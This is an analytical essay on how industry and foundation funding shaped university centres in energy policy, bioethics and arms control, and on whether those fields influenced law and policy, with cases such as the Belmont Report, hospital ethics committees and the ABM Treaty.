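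University centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, which exists to promote it. Centres less dependent on such funding wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The heavily funded centres also wrote more positively when they named companies that funded them. Only 23 per cent of the reports that the centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 said who had paid for them, so readers often could not know about these ties.

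Two professors at Columbia, the university that produced the study, have criticised it. One of them, Jason Bordoff, is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, which is among the centres the study classes as heavily funded. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, point out that VADER rates the whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gave a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas". They also found that about a third of the 1,556 passages from their centre's reports were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than proper sentences. VADER rated 68 per cent of all the passages as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each one, it rated 24 per cent as positive and 65 per cent as neutral.

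This is good evidence that VADER is a poor measure of how favourable any one report is to gas. It is weaker evidence against the difference between the two groups of centres, because the same tool scored both, and scoring every report too favourably would not by itself create a gap. Bordoff and Heal's recount covers only the Columbia centre, so it cannot show whether the gap would disappear if ChatGPT scored all 26.

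Their objection about the comparison group is more damaging. The Columbia centre writes about pipelines, markets and alliances, while many of the less dependent centres focus on climate and sustainability. A report on how gas exports affect European security will contain words such as "stability" and "peace" whoever paid for it. In *Comments on Almond et al*, a shorter version they submitted to the journal, Bordoff and Heal add that the less dependent centres were more favourable to oil than the heavily funded ones. If donations bought praise, oil should have benefited too, since most of the donor companies earn more from it. But the companies may have had more to gain from university support for gas, which they could present as a cleaner fuel for the transition away from coal.

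The finding about named companies is harder to explain by subject matter, though social media posts thanking a sponsor could account for some of it. Even if the whole pattern is real, the study cannot show that money caused it. A gas company may give to centres that already favour gas. Its money would then help those centres hire and publish more without changing anyone's mind, so the public would hear more from one side of the debate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same centres before and after they gained or lost a large donor.

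A committee at Columbia University (2026) declined to take a side in the dispute over methods. It found that fossil-fuel companies supplied 0.1 per cent of the university's sponsored research money and about 3 per cent of gifts for research and other academic work. But the Center on Global Energy Policy received far more of this money than the rest of the university combined, and fossil-fuel companies supplied roughly 15 per cent of the centre's funding in the 2025 financial year. A university can therefore be almost independent of an industry even when the unit that advises governments about that industry relies on it for a significant share of its funding.

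The energy centre received the money mostly as general-purpose gifts. The committee thought that these carried a greater risk of conflicts of interest than grants for a particular project, although they seem better for independence because the donor does not choose the question. Columbia reviews sponsored projects one by one, and the resulting papers usually acknowledge the sponsor, but no one can trace a pooled gift to a particular paper. A centre that hopes for another gift also has a reason to be careful in everything it publishes. The Center on Global Energy Policy says that funders take no part in writing, editing or approving its publications. This protects it against direct censorship, but it could still censor itself to avoid displeasing a donor.

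The committee advised Columbia to keep accepting fossil-fuel money and to disclose it more prominently. It argued that academic freedom includes the freedom to seek funding, and that the university could not sensibly sort oil companies into good and bad ones. Half of the 181 people who answered its main survey questions opposed taking the money, 30 per cent would accept it with conditions and 13 per cent without.

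Other universities have been stricter. Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens (2026), in *A tale of two discourses*, report that Princeton has refused grants from 90 coal and tar-sands companies and that Cambridge temporarily stopped taking fossil-fuel donations in March 2024. They argue that universities have cut ties with tobacco companies without harming academic freedom. The comparison with tobacco fits some research better than others. An engineer who wants to store carbon dioxide underground may need an oil company's data and equipment. Someone writing about whether governments should phase out gas needs the company's help much less and has more reason to avoid its money.

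### Bioethicists and the companies they judge

Bioethicists often assess the conduct of drug and biotechnology companies, and some have taken money from those companies. In 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, found that only one of 89 bioethics organizations had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website, and that only two of 53 bioethics journals had published disclosure requirements.

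The one organization with a published policy on conflicts of interest was the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics. At the time, it was using money from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto to develop a code of ethics for agricultural biotechnology companies, and industry officials sat on the committee writing the code. The policy evidently did not rule out this arrangement.

The Midwest Bioethics Center, a non-profit, took $587,870 from the Aventis Pharmaceutical Foundation for a project on research integrity. The centre's president called the grant "the best example of altruism", according to The Scientist's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*. The grant equalled more than a quarter of the roughly $2 million the centre received in private donations each year.

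Raising money was a problem for independent bioethics institutes as well as university centres. An article by the bioethicist Carl Elliott in the London Review of Books listed the Hastings Center and centres at Toronto, Pennsylvania, Stanford and Arizona State among those that accepted industry money. Hastings had avoided control by a philosophy department or medical school, but it still had to find donors.

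Companies also funded bioethics articles in journals. *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott, 2005) cites two of them. The drug company Eli Lilly funded one on the ethics of recruiting homeless people for research, and Glaxo funded one on biotechnology in poor countries. Each company had an obvious interest in the subject of the article it funded.

None of this shows that payment changed a conclusion. The article about homeless research subjects might have said the same thing without Lilly's money. Testing for an effect would require comparing funded and unfunded articles on the same question, and even then, any difference might arise because companies picked authors whose views they already knew. By 2008 some bioethicists were asking whether reports about ethicists for hire were exaggerated, and how much ethics research companies were actually paying for.

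Elliott also objects that ethics consultants, including unbiased ones, "look like watchdogs but can be used like showdogs". A company can answer a bad headline by saying that it consulted ethicists, even if it ignored their honest advice. Frontier labs that fund outside work on AI safety could benefit in the same way.

### Professors who refused

In the 1980s many American physicists turned down money from one of the most powerful funders in their field. President Ronald Reagan wanted to build the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Experts at Cornell thought it would not work, but that trying to build it would be dangerous and make it harder to reduce nuclear weapons. They and colleagues at the University of Illinois organized a national boycott. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 physics departments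 had pledged not to work on the programme, and so had most of the faculty in 120 other physics and engineering departments.

The boycott is good evidence that university scientists can publicly oppose a major government programme in large numbers. Many presumably had tenure and could sign without risking their jobs. Signing would have been much harder for an analyst at an institute that depended on defence contracts. But it was easy for anyone who had never planned to apply for the money, and a pledge does not show what the signatories would have done if their main grant had been at stake.

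The physicists also had support from the MacArthur Foundation, which paid for work on nuclear policy at Cornell for about 25 years. Some of the physicists it supported combined research with antinuclear activism. They could criticize the government partly because a private foundation funded their work. Cornell's researchers had less freedom when the obstacle was the foundation's own preferences, as in 2015.

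Harvard hoped that an endowment would solve this problem. When the Ford Foundation endowed Harvard's arms-control centre in 1977, an associate dean, Ira Jackson, told Kendall that the centre would no longer have to do "job shop" contract studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. But the centre kept seeking grants, and one of its projects, Managing the Atom, received more than $20 million from MacArthur between 1987 and 2021. An endowment can keep a centre open when a donor leaves, which makes it easier to refuse unwelcome conditions, but a centre that wants to grow will still need more outside funding.

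### The genome project, the Pentagon and the Kochs

Some funding is hard to judge because the funder has a clear interest in the subject, but the work might not happen without the money. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to sequence all human DNA, paid for research on its own ethical, legal and social implications. The National Institutes of Health at first set aside about 3 per cent of its genome budget for this research and later 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. Much of the money went to university researchers.

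The law reserved a fixed share of the sequencing project's budget for ethics research, so a manager who disliked what the ethicists wrote could not abolish their funding. That funding grew with the project, which gave the ethicists a reason to want the project to grow. The institute that paid for the sequencing also chose which ethics proposals to fund, so a researcher could expect a better chance of funding for a study of genetic privacy than for one arguing that the project should stop.

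The Minerva Research Initiative raised the problem more sharply. The Defense Department set it up in 2008 to fund university social science relevant to national security, and it usually spent $15 million to $20 million a year until it ended in 2025. Though very little for the Pentagon, this was a lot of money for political scientists, and some junior professors ran projects with million-dollar budgets. Critics, including many anthropologists who remembered how CIA money had damaged their profession during the Cold War, feared that the funding would pull researchers towards the military's questions.

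The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant to study American airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, with declassified data from the government. Lyall found that insurgents attacked more often and more lethally around places that had been bombed. The Pentagon can't have hoped for this result, but Lyall presented it to senior audiences in the United States and abroad. After one talk, some of the listeners saw that the Air Force could use the finding to predict where insurgents would appear and target them. They offered Lyall more recent data in exchange for running the analysis in near-real time, but Lyall declined.

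Lyall's case supports both sides. Military money funded research that produced an unwelcome finding, which would have been very hard to reach without military data. But the government controlled that data, and had already frozen Lyall's access for nearly a year after WikiLeaks published secret documents about the Iraq War, until the office that sponsored the grant intervened. A tenured professor who offends the Pentagon can keep the job but lose access to the data needed to continue the research.

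The Koch foundations present a different difficulty, because they often disagreed with the government on foreign policy. Charles and David Koch made their money in a company with large oil interests. They were libertarians who distrusted American military interventions abroad, partly because they thought war made government bigger. Between 2015 and 2019 their foundations spent about $25 million on university centres that study international security. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million in 2017. Scholars who wanted the United States to fight fewer wars gained a rich supporter, which widened the debate.

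Koch money could also alter the balance within a university. Notre Dame already had one of the country's strongest peace studies programmes, the Kroc Institute, when the Koch foundation funded a security centre there with overlapping interests. A donor who dislikes an existing institute's work can fund a second one with different staff instead of interfering with the first.

At Cornell, a professor with Koch connections offered to seek a grant for the peace studies institute. Judith Reppy, after whom the institute is named, objected strongly and repeated a warning from the institute's founder, Franklin Long, that people who sleep beside dogs catch their fleas. Long would accept money from fortunes that had harmed society only after the people who made them had died. Both Kochs were still alive, and the steering committee agreed to refuse the offer. Members also worried about the Koch foundation's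 reputation for attaching political conditions to gifts. Some had heard that its representatives attended the seminars it paid for, though others thought the representatives might learn something from attending.

Steven Miller, who directs the international security programme at Harvard's centre, took the opposite view, arguing that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, it would go to others who might be less competent or less scrupulous. This may well be true, but it would justify taking money from almost anyone. The argument also depends on the money not affecting the scholars who accept it, which is the point in dispute.

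Long's rule does more to ease the consciences of people at an institute than to protect its independence. After a founder dies, the foundation's staff can still threaten to withdraw a grant. John D. MacArthur had been dead for decades when the MacArthur Foundation's staff asked for a different project in 2015. The Cornell committee's worry about political conditions is more relevant to independence. A university can check for such conditions by reading the contract and asking who appoints the staff, who can end the grant and whether outsiders may see the terms.

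Readers also need to know who paid for the research. In a 2022 Supreme Court case that limited the government's power to regulate greenhouse gases, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited an article by Susan Dudley, who directed a regulatory studies centre at George Washington University. According to the History News Network, the centre's funders included the Kochs and the ExxonMobil Foundation, but the article did not disclose this. Sometimes the donor does not want to be named. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for a Cornell political scientist's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and its programme officer asked the author not to acknowledge the support.

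## Influence on law and policy

Justice Gorsuch cited Susan Dudley's article, the work of a university centre, in a Supreme Court opinion. The citation shows that the centre's work reached the Court, but not that it changed the Court's decision. Even a proposal that a government adopts in full may do little about the danger that prompted it. Dates can rule out some claims of influence, because a centre cannot have caused a law that passed before the centre opened.

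### The Belmont Report

Of the three fields, bioethics has the strongest claim to have gained influence by entering the university. The usual example is the *Belmont Report*, a short statement of the ethics of research on people. In July 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which published the report in April 1979. The report sets out three principles and ties each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires a fair selection of subjects. Tom Beauchamp of Georgetown's Kennedy Institute did most of the writing. The institute opened in 1971, before Congress created the commission, which is consistent with the claim that entering the university helped bioethics gain influence.

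Beauchamp had less say over the content than this suggests. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview for the Department of Health and Human Services, he recalls that the commissioners had settled on the three principles at a retreat before he joined the staff. When he asked the staff director what the principles meant, the director replied, "I'm really not sure and I'm not sure the Commission is sure", and it became Beauchamp's job to find out. The commissioners thought his draft too philosophical and had him take out references to philosophers such as Kant and Mill. He argued, without success, that their version of respect for persons mixed in considerations that belonged under beneficence.

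*The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) traces the report's three principles to a meeting in February 1976. The theologian Karen Lebacqz proposed seven, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin added the protection of the weak, and the psychiatrist Joseph Brady reduced the list to three. Congress, not the bioethicists, had asked for a list. The theologian Albert Jonsen, who sat on the commission that wrote the report, told a later national commission that the law had required them to "identify the ethical principles" for research (Jonsen, in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*).

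The people who produced the report disagreed about how much it shaped federal regulation. Jonsen and Toulmin thought it had an effect. Beauchamp and the two senior staff members were more doubtful, and saw it mainly as a general moral framework. When the HHS interviewer suggested to Beauchamp that the report was "pretty clearly the basis for the regulations", he agreed, but said this had surprised him and that he did not know how it had happened.

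The dates support the doubters, at least on the basic rules. The department published its policy on human subjects in May 1974, two months before the commission existed, and the Public Health Service had issued a policy on consent in 1966. In January 1981 the department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aligned their rules. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the distinctive features of the *Belmont Report* had no effect on the basic sections of those rules.

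The commission's other work probably mattered more than the *Belmont Report*. The commission produced about sixteen more volumes, on subjects such as children, prisoners and review boards. Beauchamp says everyone expected these to be influential, because the department had to turn their recommendations into rules or explain why not. In September 1978 the commission criticized the FDA's draft rules for review boards. The FDA withdrew the draft, and in August 1979 it proposed a version consistent with the department's. The official history on HHS's *Belmont Report* web page likewise says that the department revised its regulations on the basis of the commission's work, which included more than that report.

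There is better evidence that the three principles influenced the first rules for gene therapy. In the mid-1980s a working group at the National Institutes of Health drew up seven questions for anyone proposing to try it on patients. They covered the disease, the alternatives, the likely harms and benefits, the fair selection of patients, consent and privacy. Nagai and colleagues match the questions to the three principles. Any sensible reviewer would have asked about harms and benefits, so that part of the match proves little. The question about fair selection is more distinctive. The working group also included a former member of the National Commission, as well as LeRoy Walters, another Kennedy Institute scholar. The institutes approved the first trial under this system in 1990.

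Robert Levine, a physician rather than a philosopher, wrote the opening pages of the *Belmont Report*, which separate research from ordinary medical practice. This part of the report clearly survives in regulation. Beauchamp and Saghai note that federal rules still require special oversight for research but not for practice. They add that the commissioners were inclined to think practice needed more oversight too, but did not propose it, largely for political reasons. The commission's influence therefore depended partly on leaving out a recommendation that powerful people would have resisted.

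Nobody knows how well the resulting system protects research subjects. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* reports that in 2020 several members of Congress asked for an investigation of whether existing standards adequately protected people in clinical trials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, replied in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the department oversees about 2,300 review boards but inspects few of them. One agency aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, and the agencies have not assessed whether the boards are effective. Beauchamp thought that some researchers obtained nothing close to informed consent, and that some consent forms did more to protect the institution than the subject. A repeat of Tuskegee seems much less likely than it was in 1970, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the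 review boards rather than to changed attitudes and a more watchful press.

### Hospital ethics committees

The figures that make the spread of hospital ethics committees look like an even clearer success come from different surveys and should not be compared. Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, writes that only 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals had a committee in 1983. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up, and by 1985 the figure was 60 per cent.

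The lower figure comes from Youngner, Jackson and colleagues (1983), in *Hospital Ethics Committees*, a survey done for the commission. They telephoned 602 hospitals and counted a committee only if it could take part in decisions about particular patients before doctors withheld or withdrew life support. Seventeen hospitals had one, after closer inspection ruled out eight others that had first seemed to qualify. All 17 were among the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds, or 4.3 per cent of that group. None of the 202 smaller hospitals had a committee, so the estimate for all American hospitals was about 1 per cent.

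The 60 per cent comes from a survey by a society within the American Hospital Association. *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995) reports that the same society's 1983 survey put the figure at 26 per cent. The better comparison is therefore between 26 and 60 per cent, two years apart. That is still fast growth, but far less than a rise from 4.3 per cent.

The strict definition can't fully explain why two surveys at nearly the same time found 1 per cent and 26 per cent. It excluded about a third of the hospitals that first seemed to qualify, and cutting 26 per cent by a third would still leave about 17 per cent. Hospitals with committees may also have been more likely to answer the association's survey. In that survey, the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10 per cent between 1983 and 1985, while the share of all hospitals with committees rose from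 26 to 60 per cent. Most American hospitals are not teaching hospitals, so the mix of hospitals that replied probably changed, and the rise itself may be exaggerated.

The commission also supported ethics committees more cautiously than the usual story implies. Hoffmann (1993), in *Evaluating Ethics Committees*, quotes its advice that hospitals "should explore and evaluate" arrangements such as these committees. Heitman adds that the commission wanted more study of how the committees worked before anyone recommended them, much less required them. Its report printed a model law for setting them up, but a legislative service at Boston University's law school had written that law for another organization, which did not necessarily endorse it either.

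Other pressures on hospitals were stronger. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted her taken off a respirator. The court said the family and doctors should consult the hospital's ethics committee. It had taken the idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel, and wrongly assumed that such committees were already common. Youngner and colleagues found 17 hospitals with such committees, seven of them in New Jersey. The Quinlan case had prompted 71 per cent of the committees there but only 10 per cent of those elsewhere.

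In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination against disabled people. Associations of doctors and hospitals sued to overturn the rules and argued that local ethics review would work better than federal oversight. Ethics committees now gave hospitals a way to avoid federal intervention. By 1984 even the American Medical Association, which had opposed such committees, was calling for hospitals to form them voluntarily.

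Hoffmann thinks hospital ethics committees arose mainly because nurses, social workers and doctors wanted a better way to handle decisions about life support. Maryland made the committees compulsory in 1987, and a local comparison by Hoffmann and others gives some idea of what the law added. In 1989, 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals surveyed had a committee, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia. But 14 of 18 hospitals in Washington, D.C., also had one, without any such law.

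Accreditation drove much of the remaining spread of hospital ethics committees. From 1992 the main hospital accreditor required hospitals to have some mechanism for dealing with ethical issues, and Medicare payments could depend on accreditation. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) connects the timing to the public argument over Nancy Cruzan, whose parents fought the state of Missouri for permission to remove her feeding tube. By the end of the 1990s more than 90 per cent of hospitals had committees. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) found some kind of ethics programme in 97 per cent of the 372 hospitals that answered its survey.

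The idea of hospital ethics committees came from outside academic bioethics. Catholic bishops and hospitals in Canada called for them in 1971, four years before Teel's article. University bioethicists helped to study the committees and write handbooks for them, and the independent Hastings Center held a conference on them in 1977. Academic bioethics probably had more influence on what committee members said to one another than on whether the committees existed.

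Many of the committees have had little to do. Those that Youngner and colleagues studied reviewed about one case a year. Fox, Danis and colleagues later estimated that American hospitals carried out 68,000 ethics consultations a year, 94 per cent more than in 2000, but the growth was concentrated in large hospitals and the median hospital still did only three. In 1993 Hoffmann called the committees "largely unproven", because researchers had mostly counted members and asked users whether they were satisfied. Satisfaction with a consultation doesn't show that it led to a better decision, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it did.

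### Bioethicists and the White House

In *The History and Future of Bioethics*, Evans argues that the government's views changed after the 1980s and that it came to see bioethicists' arguments as less legitimate. Policy-makers became less inclined to take bioethicists' advice, and many observers saw bioethics debates as ordinary party politics, with Democratic and Republican bioethicists on opposite sides. He thinks the problem was limited to advice on public policy, but could spread to bioethicists' work in hospitals and on research. He proposes that the profession give up some of its work and concentrate on what it does well.

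The history of national commissions broadly supports him. Congress created the National Commission in 1974 and a successor, the President's Commission, in 1978. In 1985 Congress set up a bioethics board of its own, but members deadlocked over abortion and it had stopped functioning by 1990. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama then each created a commission by executive order. Unlike the National Commission, these could not make a department act or explain why it had not, and none of them long outlasted the president who created it. Obama's ended in January 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden replaced it.

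A commission can also be created too late to influence the decision that prompted it. Bush announced his policy on embryonic stem cells and his bioethics council in the same speech in August 2001. The council could comment on the policy and advise on later questions, but it could not have shaped the original decision.

Bioethicists kept some influence in the 1980s. The gene-therapy questions date from the middle of that decade, and in 1991 many federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared policy on human subjects that referred to the Belmont principles. Evans still credits the field with a "diffuse sort of power" over what happens to technology in *What is Bioethics?*, on his own website. But its direct influence on presidents and Congress seems to have weakened in the years when medical schools were making ethics compulsory. If university posts were enough to produce political influence,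 that influence should have grown.

### The treaty before the centres

Arms control's most celebrated success, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, came before the field's main university centres. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, in May 1972. The Ford Foundation's large grants for arms-control centres began the following year. Stanford and Cornell had started small programmes in 1970, but negotiations were already under way by then.

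The treaty rested on the idea that defending a country can make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence would be of little use against a full attack. But if the side with the defence struck first and destroyed 900 enemy missiles, it could stop the 100 that remained. In a crisis, it would have a reason to attack, and the other side would have a reason to fire before losing its missiles. Both sides would also want to build more missiles.

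Emanuel Adler uses the treaty to show how a network of experts, or epistemic community, can change what governments want. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory in the late 1950s. Some gained posts or advisory roles under Kennedy, and officials adopted their ideas. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through negotiations and scientists' meetings, and the two governments built them into the treaty. Theory had unusual influence because no leader had experienced a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Power and self-interest still mattered, but leaders needed some idea of how such a war might start before they could tell what their interests were.

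The Soviet change of mind is the best evidence for this. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument that missile defences would drive the arms race, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. In the years between, Soviet scientists heard the argument from Americans they knew, at Pugwash conferences and at meetings of a smaller Soviet-American group that Paul Doty helped run with Ford's support.

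The two governments also had simpler reasons to agree. Missile defence was expensive and did not work well. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat it. People living near the proposed American sites protested, and in 1969 the Senate split evenly over whether to go ahead. Soviet leaders may have worried mainly about losing a race against better American technology. Experts contributed to some of these pressures too, so their influence is hard to isolate.

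President Nixon's behaviour is another reason for caution, because it shows that an expert can lose access and still see a government do much of what he wanted, possibly for other reasons. In the late 1960s Nixon dropped Franklin Long, the Cornell chemist, as his choice to lead the National Science Foundation after learning that Long opposed missile defences. About three years later, Nixon signed a treaty that limited them.

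Maas, who looks to nuclear history for lessons about military AI, concludes that organized communities of experts can catalyse arms control. That seems true of 1972. The experts gave the negotiators a shared theory, but a deal still required two governments with reasons to make one. The experts had taken part in seminars and conferences for a decade, but few had a university post in arms control.

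The treaty's effect on the danger of nuclear war is disputed. It restrained a race in missile defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, but both sides still added thousands of warheads. Supporters can argue that unlimited defences would have led to larger arsenals and more dangerous crises, but nobody can know what would have happened without the treaty.

### After the centres opened

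The centres later gave their members access to the highest levels of government. William Perry of Stanford and Ashton Carter of Harvard both became secretary of defence. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Carter and colleagues at Harvard's centre published a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and others in the Senate, and within weeks Congress approved the Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons and helped deactivate thousands of warheads.

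This is the strongest evidence of the centres' influence, because the study came first, followed by the briefing, the law and the result. Nunn did not need much persuading, since he had already tried to pass a similar measure that autumn. But the researchers gave him a detailed argument when his colleagues were reluctant to spend money on a former enemy. It would have been difficult to produce that argument so quickly without a centre that had paid people to study nuclear weapons for years.

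More recent results have disappointed the field's funders. The MacArthur Foundation put about $100 million into nuclear work between 2015 and 2020 and then decided to leave the field. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, says that MacArthur left, as the Hewlett Foundation had, because of a lack of measurable progress towards its policy goals. Universities were not the only recipients, so this does not show that university centres in particular failed. The grants also coincided with a bad period for arms control, in which the United States withdrew from agreements with Iran and Russia, so even excellent work could fail to change policy.

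Onderco and a colleague interviewed more than 40 researchers, campaigners and funders, and found that they meant different things by impact. A Cameroonian activist counted getting a seat in security discussions as impact, while a German analyst counted a shift in public debate towards the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. American experts were more likely to look for binding agreements, and were more pessimistic. Funders were frustrated that they could not shift policy but pleased to have brought new people into the debate. Onderco says such groups have "not really" directly reduced the risk of nuclear use.

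The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons shows that a policy can be adopted without having much effect. Campaigners played a large part in bringing about the treaty, which the United Nations adopted in 2017, and many of them see it as proof that they succeeded. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it, and it has not led to any disarmament. Its supporters reply that it stigmatizes the weapons and may change policy later. Onderco quotes the scholar Keith Krause's gloomier suggestion that the easier an issue is for civil society to focus on, the less that working on it may do for security.

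In these interviews, people in the field assess their own work, and the Carnegie Corporation, which funds nuclear research, paid for them. The modest conclusion is more credible because the interviewees and the funder both had reason to prefer a more favorable one.

### Environmental laws came first

Congress had passed nearly all the major American environmental laws by 1991, before most of the degree programmes started. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970, and Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act that December. The Clean Water Act followed in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. A student who enrolled in a new four-year programme in the autumn of 1970 would have graduated in 1974, after all four laws had passed.

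Individual professors did influence these laws. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University, advised the Senate committee drafting the National Environmental Policy Act. In 1969 he told the committee that a statement of good intentions would achieve little unless something forced agencies to act on it. The final law required agencies to publish an account of the environmental effects of any major project before going ahead. Caldwell had been writing about environmental policy since 1963, from a post in government studies, and did not help found Indiana's School of Public and Environmental Affairs until 1972.

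The laws then influenced the universities more than the reverse. Agencies and companies needed people who could write impact statements, measure pollution and apply for permits, so colleges had a reason to train them. Many graduates must since have drafted rules and advised legislators. Their influence is difficult to trace, because they work alongside engineers, lawyers and biologists, and a rule rarely depends on its author's degree. Major new statutes became rare after 1990, just as the programmes were multiplying. This counts against the idea that more graduates lead to more laws, though it doesn't mean that the programmes failed, since Congress had become more divided over the environment.

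Environmental law also has the clearest effect on the danger it was meant to reduce. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, total emissions of six common air pollutants fell by more than three-quarters between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew several times over. Cleaner technology and the decline of some heavy industries would have brought about part of this reduction without the laws. Still, environmental studies has the best evidence that its founding laws worked, even though its degree programmes had the least to do with them. Air pollution is easier to measure than the risk of nuclear war or the quality of end-of-life decisions.

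### Scandals, movements and courts

A sceptic could say that public pressure produced all these changes and experts merely supplied the wording. Beauchamp himself doubts that the National Commission would have existed without the civil rights movement. The Tuskegee syphilis study alarmed Congress, the Quinlan case alarmed hospitals, and an oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969 helped make the environment a national issue. Environmental groups could also threaten politicians with the loss of votes, which few bioethicists or arms controllers could do.

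This explains why governments acted when they did better than it explains what they chose to do. Tuskegee made some federal response likely, but that response didn't have to be a set of three principles. The public wanted cleaner air and water in 1969, but marchers were not demanding impact statements. In each case officials under pressure turned to someone who had already thought about the problem. The New Jersey court took its answer from a doctor's law review article, and the Senate consulted Caldwell. A university centre makes it more likely that such a person exists and has time to help, but other employers can pay for that time too.

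The power of the body receiving the advice mattered at least as much as who employed the adviser. A department was obliged to respond to the National Commission, and ethics committees spread to nearly every hospital once an accreditor required a committee or something similar. Obama's bioethics commission had distinguished professors as members and a university president as chair, but it had no comparable power over the agencies it advised.

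## Whether the university homes lasted

Supporters of a new field often want a university home because universities tend to outlast a donor's interest. Ford's arms-control centres seem to bear this out, since those at Harvard, Stanford and Cornell still exist more than fifty years after the first grants. But a centre can survive while its members do less and less of the work its founders wanted. Cornell's Peace Studies Program was over thirty years old when Judith Reppy told Physics Today, "We haven't got a single PhD candidate studying nuclear weapons" (*MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions*, 2003).

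### Ford's bargain with Cornell

The Ford Foundation foresaw that universities might lose interest in arms control. In December 1978, as its first grant to Cornell was running out, it offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment of $750,000. Cornell had to provide the rest and give the programme a yearly sum on top of the endowment's income, starting at $30,000 and rising with the university's operating budget. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and told McGeorge Bundy that the university would look for more endowment, hoping to keep inflation from eroding the fund's yield.

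The university's extra $30,000 a year was a large part of the deal. At a typical payout rate of 5 per cent, the endowment would have produced $37,500 a year, less than half of the $80,000 a year that Ford's first grant had provided. The university's contribution would have brought the total to $67,500.

Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist, says the university never paid the extra sum. He is a party to the dispute, since he has long been involved in the programme and wrote to a vice provost about the matter in 2016. Cornell's administrators might give a different account. Evangelista concedes that Ford's letter is ambiguous about whether the payment should follow prices or the university's budget. That affects how much Cornell would owe by now, but not whether it owed the first $30,000.

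In 1983, after Reppy came across the old commitments, Robert Barker, a Cornell vice president, drafted a memorandum saying that the university might be "delinquent" in "another aspect" of its commitment to Ford. He meant Rhodes's promise to look for more endowment, and wrote that Cornell had not done so. The memorandum makes Evangelista's account easier to believe, though it does not settle the question of the $30,000. Cornell did provide office space and administrative help through its centre for international studies, but both shrank over time.

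Nobody made Cornell pay the missing $30,000 a year, which would be worth nearly $150,000 a year today. Ford could have threatened to take back its endowment, but Evangelista suggests that foundations lose the will to enforce old agreements as their interests change and their staff forget the terms. The endowment survived, and so did the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant had supported.

Harvard and Stanford raised more money. Stanford matched its Ford endowment in full, and the Belfer family re-endowed Harvard's centre in 1997 and gave it their name. Both centres took on subjects beyond arms control, and Harvard's now works on energy and cybersecurity as well as nuclear weapons. Much of the money for Harvard's nuclear work came from renewable MacArthur grants, so even an endowed centre can depend on grant renewals for the work its founders cared about.

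### When the foundations left

Private money for this work peaked in the 1980s. Ruth Adams, who ran the MacArthur Foundation's peace and security programme for seven years from 1984, helped give $133 million to 655 recipients. After the Cold War, the Ford and MacArthur foundations took up other causes, and MacArthur ended its institutional support for Cornell's programme.

Some of the later losses had little to do with the field. The fall in technology shares from 2000 cut the assets of many foundations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which relied entirely on AOL Time Warner stock, lost millions and stopped considering unsolicited proposals. In the autumn of 2001, two more funders, the W. Alton Jones and Merck Company foundations, stopped funding international security, just as the September 11 attacks made many people more worried about it.

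Universities did not make up the difference. Frank von Hippel, a security specialist at Princeton, told Physics Today that he knew of no new faculty appointment in the field anywhere in the country since the end of the Cold War. He said that physics departments did not regard analyzing nuclear weapons policy as physics, and that biologists took the same view of biological weapons policy.

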